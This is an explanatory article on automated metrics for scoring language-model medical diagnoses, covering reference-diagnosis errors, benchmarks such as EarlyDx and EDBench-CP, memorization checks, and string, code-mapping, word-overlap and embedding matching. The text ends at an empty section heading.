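# Automated metrics for scoring medical diagnoses made by language models

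## What is scored when a language model makes a diagnosis

An automated metric for medical diagnosis is a formula that gives a computer's diagnosis a numerical score by comparing it with one already accepted as correct. Researchers now apply these formulas to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM learns from huge amounts of text and writes text in reply to requests, so a researcher can describe a patient to it and ask for a diagnosis. A doctor could mark each reply, but doctors' time is expensive and some tests contain thousands of cases.

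Most researchers therefore use a program to score diagnoses. In *Large language models for disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature from January 2019 to 18 July 2024 and found 266 studies that used automated evaluation, 112 that used human experts, and 20 that used an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another system's output. Some studies used more than one method. Researchers usually want to know whether the diagnosis was right. In *Large Language Models in Medical Diagnostics* (2025), a review that searched the literature up to January 2025, 77 of the 95 studies assessed diagnostic accuracy.

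The results often reach the public as a single figure. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the company's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The figure came from a peer-reviewed study that used controlled simulations, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). To interpret it, readers need to know which cases the system and the doctors worked on and what counted as a correct answer.

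### Diagnosis and differential diagnosis

A diagnosis is the name a clinician gives to the condition behind a patient's health problem. The word also refers to the process of identifying that condition, which the National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes as a cycle. Clinicians interview the patient, do a physical exam and order tests. They interpret this information, choose a working diagnosis, and repeat the cycle if the information doesn't fit it.

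Early on, the working diagnosis is often a list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings, usually in order of likelihood. Clinicians call this list a differential diagnosis. For someone who arrives with chest pain, the list might be heart attack, pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), pneumonia and strained muscle. Each test result can move a condition up, down or off the list. Once only one or two remain, the clinician checks whether the leading candidate accounts for the signs and symptoms. Treatment can start before the diagnosis is certain, because the clinician only needs to be sure enough to make a good decision about what to do next.

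An automated metric captures little of this cycle because it usually scores one answer from one moment. The choice of moment affects what a model can fairly be expected to know. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 154,834 emergency department visits that ended in a hospital admission and cuts off each patient's record at the time of admission. Earlier tests had paired early information with discharge diagnoses, which draw on the whole hospital stay, so a model could lose marks for failing to name something that nobody could have known yet.

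### Four forms of answer

The form in which a model gives its diagnosis largely decides which metrics a researcher can use.

The simplest form of diagnosis is a label from a fixed list. The list may have two entries ("pulmonary embolism" and "no pulmonary embolism") or well over a thousand. Long lists usually come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the code system that hospitals use for records and billing. MDS-ED, an earlier emergency-medicine test, uses 1,428 ICD codes. Labels are easy to score because a computer only has to check whether two codes are identical, but they leave out detail. Li and colleagues counted 13,172 distinct diagnosis titles in their emergency records, but only 2,152 categories when they kept just the first three characters of each code. The category for fractures of the wrist and hand, S62, includes 210 different diagnoses. It does not record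 which bone broke, on which side, or whether the pieces moved out of place.

Free text keeps that detail. The model writes the diagnosis in its own words, as a doctor would in a note, so the researcher has to account for different wordings of the same diagnosis.

A model can also return a ranked list of possible diagnoses, known as a differential diagnosis. In *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026), the model ranks up to seven diagnoses per case. The reference is also a set, with 2 to 19 medical concepts, and combines the final diagnosis with the differential diagnosis that a physician wrote for the case.

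The last form is a number. It may be a probability, such as a 0.7 chance of pulmonary embolism, or a severity score, such as a patient's expected result on a depression questionnaire.

The same model can produce all four kinds of output for one patient, depending on its instructions. For the person with chest pain, it might return a yes-or-no answer ("pulmonary embolism: yes"), a free-text diagnosis ("acute clot in the right lung, probably after a long flight"), a ranked list with pulmonary embolism above pneumonia, or a probability of 0.7.

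### From the case to the matched answer

Every test starts from a set of cases. Many researchers use case vignettes, which are short written descriptions of real or invented patients. *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* explains that they do so largely because involving real patients can raise ethical problems and one patient is hard to compare with another. A typical vignette gives the patient's age, sex, relevant medical history and symptoms. *Online Symptom Checkers* points out that whoever assesses a vignette cannot ask further questions or examine the patient.

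Harder cases come from the clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), published case discussions from Massachusetts General Hospital in which an expert physician reasons through a real case in front of colleagues. The series dates from 1923. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, describe the cases as highly curated and dense with information because they are meant for teaching. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the cases overrepresent unusual and difficult illnesses, and because they are public, some of the answers may be in a model's training data.

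Hospital records are messier. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) is a database of de-identified records from 364,627 emergency and intensive care patients at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2022. It stores diagnoses as billing codes. EarlyDx draws on this database and has large gaps, since only 16% of the visits in EarlyDx have laboratory results with a time stamp before admission.

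Researchers then decide how to present the case to the model. Many provide all the information at once. In *DxDirector*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the model only the patient's vague opening complaint and made it ask for the rest, with a second language model playing the physician who supplies test results on request. This is harder than diagnosing the same case from a full summary. Small changes in wording can also affect accuracy. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which asking for the "primary diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" cut accuracy on cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, by 10.6%.

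The model's diagnosis may be anywhere in a reply of several paragraphs. To extract it, a researcher can tell the model to end with its diagnosis after a set phrase, such as "The final diagnosis is", and have a short program keep whatever follows the phrase. If the model omits the phrase, the program may find nothing, and a correct diagnosis in the reply can count as wrong.

The next step is matching, or deciding whether the extracted diagnosis and the reference diagnosis name the same condition. This is trivial with codes but not with free text. Li and colleagues give the example of "CAD" and "coronary artery disease", which share no words, and they use an LLM judge to decide. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) scores a match as 1 and anything else as 0. Under its rule, "pneumonia" matches "bacterial pneumonia" because the core condition is the same, but "infection" is too vague to match "urinary tract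 infection".

### The four counts

Once each answer has been marked right or wrong, a program can count the results. Suppose a model reads the records of 1,000 emergency patients with chest pain, 50 of whom have a pulmonary embolism. The model diagnoses pulmonary embolism in 90 patients, and 40 of those diagnoses are correct.

Every patient therefore falls into one of four groups. The 40 patients with a clot whom the model flags are true positives, and the 50 patients without a clot whom it flags are false positives. The 10 patients with a clot whom the model does not flag are false negatives. The remaining 900 patients, who have no clot and are not flagged, are true negatives.

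| | Pulmonary embolism | No pulmonary embolism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model flags the patient** | 40 (true positives) | 50 (false positives) | 90 |
| **Model does not flag the patient** | 10 (false negatives) | 900 (true negatives) | 910 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Machine learning researchers call this table a confusion matrix. Most of the familiar measures are calculated from its four cells, as *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* explains for work on psychiatric records. The two kinds of error have very different consequences for patients, since a false positive here may mean an unnecessary scan, while a false negative may mean that someone goes home with an untreated clot.

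The table is harder to fill in when diagnoses are written as free text. Suppose a patient's record contains pulmonary embolism and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), and the model writes "lung clot", "pneumonia" and "AF". Li and colleagues' judge matches the two lists' diagnoses one to one and returns the number of matched pairs, here two. Those are the true positives, and "pneumonia", which has no match, is a false positive. If the record had also contained kidney failure, that would have been a false negative. True negatives can't be sensibly counted, because the model has also left thousands of other diseases unmentioned.

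The last step is to average the scores. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) each model answered every NEJM case 20 times. The score for a case was the share of those 20 answers that included the correct final diagnosis, and the overall score was the mean across cases. If a model names the right disease in 18 of 20 answers on one case and 6 of 20 on another, the two cases score 0.9 and 0.3, for a mean of 0.6. With only one answer per case, the same model could have scored 0, 0.5 or 1 overall.

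When patients can have more than one diagnosis, the score also depends on whether the researcher averages over patients or over diagnoses. Suppose one patient has a single recorded diagnosis, which the model finds, and another has four, of which it finds one. Averaging over patients gives 62.5%, the mean of 100% and 25%. Averaging over diagnoses gives 40%, because the model found two of the five. Li and colleagues report both kinds of score.

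### Three families of measure

Zhou and colleagues sort the automated measures for diagnoses into three families, which follow the form of the model's answer fairly closely.

| Family | Answer it suits | What it measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | A label, or the probability of one | Whether the model separates patients with a condition from those without it | Accuracy, precision, recall, F1, AUC |
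| Ranked list | A differential diagnosis | Whether correct diagnoses appear among the first few items | Top-k accuracy, top-k precision |
| Regression | A severity score or other quantity | How far the number lies from the true one | Mean squared error, mean absolute error |

The table has no separate row for free text because a free-text diagnosis is either right or wrong after matching, so researchers score it like a label. For a ranked list of free-text diagnoses, they match each item and then score the list with the ranked-list metrics.

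The review also marks each measure with a letter. "G" means that the measure requires a ground-truth (reference) diagnosis, and every measure in the table above has a "G". Some automated measures have a "T" instead, for textual descriptions such as explanations. These include BLEU and ROUGE, which count the runs of words that a generated text shares with a reference text, so they also need a reference. Human experts can use their own judgment instead, but they are slow and expensive and may disagree with each other. The reference itself often comes from people. In *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics*, a review that covers diagnosis among other uses, 33 of 40 studies scored their models against labels assigned by human annotators.

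Zhou and colleagues point out that automated measures depend on a reference diagnosis, which may not be available. The reference can also be wrong, in which case a model can lose marks for a correct diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues also note that the measures cannot take account of context, including whether an explanation is readable or clinically useful, and struggle to assess whether the reasoning behind a diagnosis is medically correct. Buckley and colleagues similarly object that almost all tests on the NEJM conferences score only the final diagnosis, although the expert's real work in those cases is the argument that leads to it. Interpreting a diagnostic score therefore requires knowing how far to trust the reference, and how much can be inferred from a correct diagnosis about the reasoning or about what happens to the patient.

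## Where the reference diagnosis comes from and how its errors enter the score

Researchers rarely know for certain what a patient had, so they use a doctor's discharge diagnosis, a billing code, an expert panel's vote, the answer printed in a published case, or a pathologist's findings as the reference diagnosis. Each of these can be wrong, and some are wrong often enough to change a score by ten points or more.

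### Discharge diagnoses and billing codes

A discharge diagnosis is what the treating doctor writes when the patient leaves the hospital. By then the doctor has seen the test results and the response to treatment, so it is usually better informed than anything written on the first day. But it is still one team's opinion, and the team may have missed a disease.

Billing codes add another step where errors can enter. In most Canadian hospitals, an emergency physician writes the diagnosis in words and a specialist coder later translates it into an ICD code. Burles, Innes and colleagues (2017), in *Limitations of pulmonary embolism ICD-10 codes in emergency department administrative data*, checked this translation at four emergency departments in Calgary. Of 1,453 patients with a code for pulmonary embolism, 257 (17.7%) did not have an embolism. In 193 of these cases, the physician had written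 something like "rule out PE", meaning that the patient might have an embolism, and the coder had recorded an embolism. The other 64 should have had unrelated codes, such as chest pain or anxiety. The coders also gave a different code, or no code, to 117 patients who had an embolism.

A model that diagnosed these patients perfectly would have flagged the 1,313 who really had an embolism and nobody else. Scored against the codes, it would appear to have missed 257 of 1,453 embolisms, and 117 of its correct diagnoses would count as false positives.

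Codes for other conditions vary widely in accuracy. Campbell, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, reviewed 280 studies that compared codes with another source, most often the medical chart. In the middle half of the results, codes identified 44.0% to 91.4% of the patients who had the condition, and 59.4% to 91.1% of the patients with the code had the condition.

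Some registries are more accurate. *The predictive value of ICD-10 diagnostic coding* found that more than 90% of coded diagnoses in Denmark's national patient registry were correct for almost all of the 19 serious conditions it covered. But the researchers checked each code against the discharge summary or medical record, so a code that copied a doctor's mistake would have counted as correct.

### Pathology and autopsy

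A pathologist can sometimes catch the doctor's mistake by examining tissue. Autopsies are especially useful because they can reveal diseases that nobody suspected. Researchers usually classify the errors using the Goldman criteria. According to *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine*, a class I error is a missed major diagnosis that would have changed the patient's treatment and might have affected survival. A class II error is also a missed major diagnosis, but it would not have changed treatment.

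Major diagnostic errors are common in these autopsy studies. In *Factors associated with misdiagnosis*, which covers 289 autopsies over 14 years, the doctors' and pathologists' diagnoses agreed in 64% of cases, and 30% of cases had major errors. A South African study, *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis*, found a major discrepancy in 51 of 267 records (19.1%).

These rates don't apply to ordinary patients. Only 14% of the people who died during the 14-year study had an autopsy, and doctors may be more likely to request one when a death puzzles them. The sample also included only people who had died, and a missed diagnosis is more likely among them than among patients who recovered. Still, the figures show that a final diagnosis can be seriously wrong without anyone noticing while the patient is alive.

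Autopsies don't always settle the diagnosis either. In *Clinico-Pathological Discrepancies in the Diagnosis of Causes of Maternal Death*, pathologists reached no diagnosis for 8 of 139 women (5.7%). In another 19 cases (13.7%), two separate evaluations differed on how wrong the doctors had been. For many conditions, such as migraine or depression, no tissue sample could confirm the diagnosis.

### Expert panels and published answers

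Researchers who have no decisive test can ask several experts and take the majority view. This makes the reference diagnosis less dependent on one person's quirks, but it doesn't help much if all the experts are relying on the same poor evidence, such as a blurry photograph.

For a published case, the reference is the diagnosis given in the report. Authors tend to write up cases that someone eventually solved, so this diagnosis is probably more reliable than a typical billing code. The description of the case is the weaker part. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Before the Answer* that authors write case reports after they know the diagnosis. They can easily keep the findings that point to it and leave out the dead ends, which gives a model an easier problem than the doctors had.

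### The arithmetic of a wrong reference

Suppose a test has 1,000 cases and the reference diagnosis is wrong in 100 of them. A model that is right every time will agree with the reference in only the other 900, so it scores 90%.

If a model and the reference are each right in 90% of cases and their errors are independent, both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. Both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases, and the model is marked correct in those cases only if the two wrong answers match. They always match when there are only two possible answers, which brings the score to 82%, but they rarely match when there are thousands of possible diseases, so the score stays close to 81%.

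If the reference diagnoses are right in 90% of cases, a model that makes exactly the same mistakes scores 100%, although it is also right in only 90% of cases.

| Model | Cases it really gets right | Score against a reference that is 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 90% |
| Errors unrelated to the reference's errors | 90% | About 81% |
| Same errors as the reference | 90% | 100% |

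Reference errors that are unrelated to the models' own errors have a limited effect on a comparison. Two models that are right 95% and 85% of the time would score about 86% and 77%, so the better model still ranks first. Errors that a model shares with the reference can reverse the ranking. In the table, the model that copies the reference's mistakes scores higher than the model that makes none, so a researcher who saw only the scores would choose the worse model.

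A model trained on records from the same hospital that supplies the test cases can score well by reproducing that hospital's recording errors. If the hospital's coders record "rule out PE" as a pulmonary embolism, the model learns to make the same error, and its answer is scored as correct. Researchers normally keep training and test patients separate, but this doesn't prevent the problem because the same coders handled both groups. Testing at another hospital would expose local habits, but not mistakes that doctors make everywhere.

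EarlyDx, the test of emergency diagnoses described earlier, gives some idea of how much this matters. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 113,814 visits and tested it on other patients from the same hospital. It scored 0.51 on F1, which combines the share of its diagnoses that were correct with the share of recorded diagnoses it found. The best general-purpose model without this training scored 0.40, and a clinician who worked through 1,000 of the visits scored 0.31.

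Part of the trained model's lead comes from having learned how the hospital keeps records. The reference has about 1.4 diagnoses per visit. The model gave about 1.2, whereas the clinician gave 2.58, and most of the clinician's extra diagnoses counted as errors.

Copying can't explain all of it, however. A program that found the most similar training patient and reused that patient's diagnoses scored only 0.13. Li and colleagues also rescored 1,000 visits, keeping only the diagnoses that at least three of four experts agreed were supported by the evidence. The trained model's lead over the best general-purpose model grew from 0.19 to 0.27, which would be unexpected if the trained model were mainly reproducing bad labels. The experts reviewed only diagnoses already in the record, so this check could not reveal diseases the hospital had missed.

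### Real chest-pain records: EDBench-CP

EDBench-CP, a test by Wu and colleagues, shows how hospital records can be turned into references. It contains 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database that EarlyDx also uses. The model starts with the patient's history and the triage record, which includes the main complaint and vital signs. It then requests examinations, heart tracings, blood tests or scans and receives the patient's actual results, but it gets no result for a test the treating team never ordered. After at most 20 steps, it must submit a primary diagnosis and any secondary ones in its own words. An LLM judge grades the list against the discharge diagnosis. Wu and colleagues found that the judge's marks were closer to a physician's than word-overlap scores were.

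The researchers could extract a primary discharge diagnosis for 9,073 of the visits. The most common was "chest pain" (673 visits, 7.4%), followed by NSTEMI, a type of heart attack (5.2%), and "atypical chest pain" (3.9%).

The reference diagnosis can simply be the complaint that the patient arrived with. Wu and colleagues explain that "chest pain" is a legitimate discharge diagnosis, which means that the doctors ruled out the dangerous causes without identifying a specific one. But it is hard to score against, because a model that answers "strained chest muscle" may well be right, and the record contains nothing that could confirm it.

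The remaining diagnoses vary widely. It takes 94 labels to cover half of the visits, so a short multiple-choice list would leave out many of the real answers. A discharge summary also lists every problem the hospital managed during the stay. The judge must therefore identify which entry explains the chest pain before grading.

The patient histories caused more trouble because the only written history in MIMIC-IV comes from the discharge summary, which the doctor writes after making the diagnosis and which often reveals it. One history mentioned that the patient had started a blood thinner for a possible heart attack and gave the test results that had prompted the treatment. A model could score well on such a case just by finding the diagnosis in the history.

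Wu and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the histories as a doctor could have written them when the patient arrived. This produced a usable history for 9,275 visits. The table shows how many histories had each kind of giveaway removed.

| Information removed | Histories affected |
|---|---|
| Test results | 8,356 |
| Events in the emergency department | 8,240 |
| Treatments | 7,393 |
| Diagnoses | 4,754 |
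| Outcomes | 1,349 |

About half of the histories had therefore contained a diagnosis from the current visit. The rewriting model also occasionally reported that a text was clean when the sentence giving away the diagnosis was still there. The researchers added a rule-based program to look for anything the model had missed, and reran the model up to twice when the program found something. They also excluded 212 visits in which the recorded complaint was itself a diagnosis, such as "STEMI", another type of heart attack.

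The best of the ten models that Wu and colleagues tested was correct on only about half of 400 sampled visits. Some of the errors may come from the record or the discharge diagnosis rather than the model. The researchers acknowledge that some visits cannot be diagnosed from the record, for example because the decisive evidence was at another hospital or a doctor saw it at the bedside and never wrote it down. The discharge diagnosis can also be wrong, or rest on information that arrived after the emergency visit.

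### The final diagnosis and the best diagnosis at the time

Late information creates a problem even when the final diagnosis is correct. Suppose 100 patients look identical on arrival, but 70 turn out to have pneumonia and 30 a pulmonary embolism. The best single answer for each patient is pneumonia, which scores 70% against the final diagnoses. No model could expect to do better from the same evidence. If one scored 95%, the most likely explanation would be that information about the final diagnoses had leaked to it.

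A researcher can check which diagnoses the evidence supported at the time. Li and colleagues had a language model compare 242,729 recorded emergency diagnoses with the information available when the patient was admitted. It found direct support for 32.7% of them and only indirect support, such as a medication the patient was already taking, for another 37.0%. The remaining 30.4% had no support, often because they depended on a laboratory culture that came back later or a scan from another hospital. The main EarlyDx score counts only the diagnoses with direct support.

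Deciding what counts as support requires judgment. When four experts reviewed a sample of 1,000 visits, at least three agreed with the language model's classification in 76% of cases. The cutoff time is also debatable. A patient may have a scan before admission, but the report may not be available to a doctor until afterwards. The typical delay for radiology was 1.8 hours. When Li and colleagues allowed only those laboratory results and radiology reports that a doctor could already have read, their trained model's F1 fell from 0.546 to 0.512.

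Even without unsupported diagnoses, the reference list omits suspicions that turned out to be wrong. Suppose a patient has chest pain and low oxygen, and the doctor suspects an embolism and orders a scan, which is clear. The doctor was right to check, but the embolism won't appear among the billed diagnoses, so a model that raises the same possibility gets a false positive. This helps explain the clinician's low score on EarlyDx and makes a low score there weak evidence of bad judgment.

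### When the experts disagree

Some cases have no agreed diagnosis to score against. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models these cases as biased coin tosses. The paper assumes that if three of five doctors choose a diagnosis, another doctor with similar training has a 60% chance of choosing it, so that doctor's expected accuracy against the majority is also 60%. Over 100 such cases, the doctor has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more. If nine in ten doctors agree on each case, the chance rises to 99%.

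Results on real chest X-rays matched the prediction well. The researchers used the majority vote of five radiologists as the reference for 500 images and scored three other radiologists against it. The three averaged 95% accuracy where the five had agreed and 63% where the five had split three to two.

Disagreement within the panel can also make a weak model look like an expert. When the task was to spot medical devices, such as tubes, the radiologists' F1 was 0.98 on images where the panel agreed, and two leading models were more than 22 points behind. On images where the panel was split, the radiologists fell to 0.72 while the models stayed at around 0.76. Averaging all the images would hide most of this, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement.

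People sometimes treat agreement between experts as a ceiling on what a model can achieve. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) describes a version of this argument for programs that outline skin lesions. If experienced dermatologists disagree about 10% of an image, it may be unreasonable to expect a program to match any one of them on more than 90%.

The argument works for agreement with a single expert, but not for agreement with a majority vote. A model that learned to predict the panel's vote could score 100% on cases where a typical doctor scores 60%. It would outscore every doctor on the test without being any better at recognizing the disease.

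In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) keep disagreement between dermatologists in the reference instead of settling it by vote. They studied programs that use photographs to choose among 419 skin conditions. For every case, several dermatologists each gave a ranked list of conditions. The usual approach gives a condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third, adds up the points, and treats the condition with the highest total as the only correct answer.

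In one of their cases, six dermatologists looked at a skin growth. If tied conditions each get full points, hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, ranks first with 3.5 points, and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, has 3.33. A model whose top three includes hemangioma but not melanoma would get full marks, although five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma and only four listed hemangioma.

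Stutz and colleagues use the rankings to generate 1,000 plausible sets of probabilities for the conditions. The score is the share of sets in which the most probable condition is among the model's top three. In this case, the model that didn't list melanoma scored 0.70 with one statistical method and 0.52 with another. A model that listed both conditions scored 1.00 and 0.99.

In the dataset, at least a quarter of the cases had a notably uncertain top diagnosis. Accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points depending on which plausible set of reference answers the researchers used, which matters when two models' scores are only a point or two apart. The usual approach typically overestimated performance.

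The method requires somebody to decide how far to trust the dermatologists. Less trust spreads the probabilities more widely and lowers the scores. No level of trust is obviously correct, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of levels. The method also cannot detect a mistake that all the dermatologists share.

It also requires each expert's separate opinion, which public datasets don't always preserve. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares models with one dermatologist at a time, leaving that dermatologist's opinion out of the reference. The researchers started with 318 cases that all three dermatologists had considered clear enough to assess. They could reconstruct which dermatologist had given which opinion in only 78, and the dermatologists had been less confident about those cases than about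 the 240 excluded.

### Cases the model may have read

A correct reference diagnosis can still produce a misleading score if it was in the model's training data. This is a particular concern with published cases such as the NEJM conferences, because the model might reproduce the printed answer without working out the diagnosis from the case. Its score would then be weak evidence of how well it would diagnose a new patient.

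The simplest safeguard against memorization is to use cases published after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. A researcher can also compare scores on cases from before and after that date. Much lower scores on the newer cases suggest that the model memorized some of the older ones, although the newer cases might just be harder.

A model may have already seen even a recently published case, because its authors may have presented it at a conference or posted an early version online. A model with web access can look the case up. The test also goes out of date quickly, since cases that are new to this year's model may be in the training text of next year's.

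This safeguard isn't available for MIMIC-IV, whose records end in 2022. Access to the database is restricted, but text derived from it circulates widely, so Li and colleagues tested for memorization directly. They cut off 200 radiology reports in the middle of the findings, asked three models to continue them, and looked for runs of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) that exactly matched the missing text. GPT-5.5 produced such a run in 6.3% of its continuations and Claude Opus 4.8 in 3.2%, while the open-weight model Nemotron-550B produced none. No continuation shared a ten-token run with a randomly chosen report.

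The longest match was only twelve tokens, which could be standard radiology phrasing. Li and colleagues conclude that they can neither establish memorization nor rule out earlier exposure for the two proprietary models. The pattern of errors is some evidence against memorization. A model that had memorized the patients' cases should be able to name diagnoses that the record doesn't mention, but the models without EarlyDx training found only 3% to 31% of those.

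## Deciding whether two diagnoses are the same

Even with a correct reference diagnosis, a scoring program must decide whether the model's answer names the same condition. Comparing the words is unreliable. "NSTEMI" and "acute non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction" are the same type of heart attack but share no words. "Type A aortic dissection" and "type B aortic dissection" differ by one letter. Both are tears in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, but a type A tear involves the section next to the heart and needs emergency surgery, while doctors usually treat a type B tear with drugs. Wu and colleagues use the heart attack pair and a similar aortic pair to explain why they didn't compare words to score EDBench-CP, their test on emergency chest-pain records.

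A matching error can count against a model twice. Suppose the reference diagnosis is "pulmonary embolism" and the model's answer is "lung clot". A program that doesn't match the two terms counts a false positive, because "lung clot" isn't in the reference, and a false negative, because "pulmonary embolism" isn't in the answer.

Tests also differ in how close a diagnosis must be to the correct one, so the same answer can be right on one test and wrong on another. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models diagnose over a conversation, counts the same disease at a different stage or severity as a match, but not a complication of the disease. In *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025) treat two related diseases, such as two caused by the same germ in the same organ, as a match if they can't be distinguished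 using the patient's data. Wu and colleagues give partial credit for confusing NSTEMI with unstable angina, in which the heart gets too little blood but its muscle doesn't die.

### Comparing the text directly

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem, because the program only has to compare two letters. But the list of options also helps the model. Across the 1,035 cases in ROUNDS, which come mostly from medical exams, seven models averaged 76.9% with options and 57.0% without them.

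The simplest method for free-text answers is an exact string match. The program usually converts both names to lower case and removes punctuation, then accepts the answer if they are identical. This method rarely accepts a wrong answer, although it can when an abbreviation has two meanings, such as "MS" for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. Its main failure is rejecting correct answers, since any synonym, abbreviation or spelling mistake prevents a match. Wu and colleagues still had 3,389 different labels after cleaning up the primary discharge diagnoses in their chest-pain records and merging the common abbreviations.

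A fuzzy string match tolerates small differences in text. In ROUNDS, the model answers without seeing the options from the original exam question. A program then compares its answer with each option and scores their similarity out of 100. It accepts an option that scores at least 80 and is at least 5 points ahead of the next one. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 50.0% under these rules. When Fang and colleagues passed the unresolved answers to an LLM judge, the score rose to 75.9%.

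The other six models scored between 19.6 and 22.4 points higher with the judge than with string matching, and the order of the seven stayed the same. String matching was therefore good enough to rank these models, but it greatly understated how well all of them did.

The scoring method also changed the size of the study's main result. After each model had given a diagnosis, the researchers suggested a wrong one and attributed it either to experienced clinicians or to neighbors with no medical training. All seven models were less accurate after the clinicians' advice than after the neighbors', whichever scoring method the researchers used. For MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, the difference was 36.8 points with the judge but 25.9 with string matching alone.

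### Mapping names to disease codes

Another approach is to translate both diagnoses into a standard vocabulary and compare the results. Jia, Duan and colleagues (2024) did this with Chinese medical records in *medIKAL*. Their program extracts the disease names from the model's answer and from the record, then links each name to an ICD-10 term if their similarity is at least 0.5. It compares the two sets of terms to count true positives, false positives and false negatives.

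This method recognizes synonyms as long as both names lead to the same term, and it gives the same result every time. But if the model uses a name that isn't in the ICD-10 list, the program may choose a term that only looks similar, and the final score won't show the mistake. Jia and colleagues give the threshold but not how often the program finds the right term. With the smallest language model, six of the methods they compared had F1 scores between 35.1% and 36.6%, so a few mapping errors that affected one method more than another could change their ranking.

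Even if diagnoses could be mapped to codes perfectly, evaluators would still have to decide how detailed the codes should be. Sarvari and Al-fagih, who work for the medical AI company Rhazes AI, planned to compare ICD codes for 1,000 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV. They dropped the plan because the codes distinguish between acute and chronic disease and between degrees of severity, while the data they gave the models often lacked the history needed to make those distinctions. Some of the codes, such as the one for homelessness, weren't diagnoses. Shortening the codes makes matching easier but merges different conditions.

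An LLM judge compared the diagnoses instead, using the loose rule about related diseases. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5, found 97.4% of the diagnoses that the judge considered inferable from the data. That figure is less impressive than it looks because one of the prompts asked for as many diagnoses as possible, and wrong extra diagnoses didn't lower the score.

### Counting shared words

Word-overlap measures compare two texts and return a number between 0 and 1. They come from research on translation and summarization, where a good text is likely to reuse many of the reference's words. One of the simplest, ROUGE-1 recall, is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the answer. If the reference is "acute pulmonary embolism", an answer that contains "pulmonary" and "embolism" but not "acute" scores 2/3.

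| Model's answer | Is it the same condition? | ROUGE-1 recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | Yes | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Acute pulmonary edema | No, this is fluid in the lungs | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Lung clot | Yes | 0/3 = 0 |

BLEU calculates the share of one- to four-word runs in the answer that also appear in the reference, and lowers the score if the answer is too short. It is a poor fit for diagnoses because a three-word diagnosis contains no four-word runs.

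Researchers usually clean the texts before counting, which can introduce new errors. Wu and colleagues removed generic words such as "acute", which would fix the tie between embolism and edema in the table. They also removed anything shorter than three characters. This rule deletes "PE", the usual abbreviation for pulmonary embolism, and makes type A and type B aortic dissection identical.

With long lists, a model can score well by repeating conditions that were already known. One list in EDBench-CP missed a pulmonary embolism but included the patient's other illnesses. Its ROUGE-1 recall was 0.75, but a physician gave it 1 out of 5, the lowest possible mark.

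### Comparing meanings with embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. The model that produces embeddings is trained to give similar lists to texts with related meanings. To compare two diagnoses, a program calculates the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. This method can identify "ringworm" and "tinea corporis" as related even though they share no words.

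*Mind the Rarities* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to score lists of possible skin diseases. The embeddings came from DermLIP, a model trained on more than a million skin images with captions, which turns each disease name into 512 numbers. Nearly all skin diseases have somewhat similar embeddings in this model, with similarities from about 0.6 to 1.0, so the researchers rescaled that range to 0 to 1. A raw similarity of 0.9, for example, becomes 0.75. The program discards pairs of diagnoses whose similarity is below a threshold, then repeatedly matches the most similar remaining pair, using each diagnosis at most once, until no more matches are possible. It can then calculate precision and recall from the matches.

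Different but related diseases also get similar embeddings. Psoriasis and eczema, for example, can look alike and often appear in the same lists of possible diagnoses. The researcher has to find a similarity threshold that accepts "ringworm" as a match for "tinea corporis" but rejects "eczema" for "psoriasis", and there may not be one that works for every pair.

Liu and colleagues asked three dermatologists to rate how similar the model's diagnosis was to the reference in 50 cases. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the DermLIP similarities, where 1 would mean that both put the cases in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. This is a weak correlation, although the paper calls it strong. BERTScore, a general-purpose measure based on embeddings, did worse, with a correlation of -0.01.

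When dermatologists chose the more similar of two pairs of diseases, DermLIP agreed with them 78.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for BERTScore and 50% for guessing. But knowing which pair is more similar doesn't establish whether the two diseases in either pair count as the same diagnosis. Liu and colleagues needed a yes or no for the final diagnosis, so they used an LLM judge.

### Asking a language model to judge

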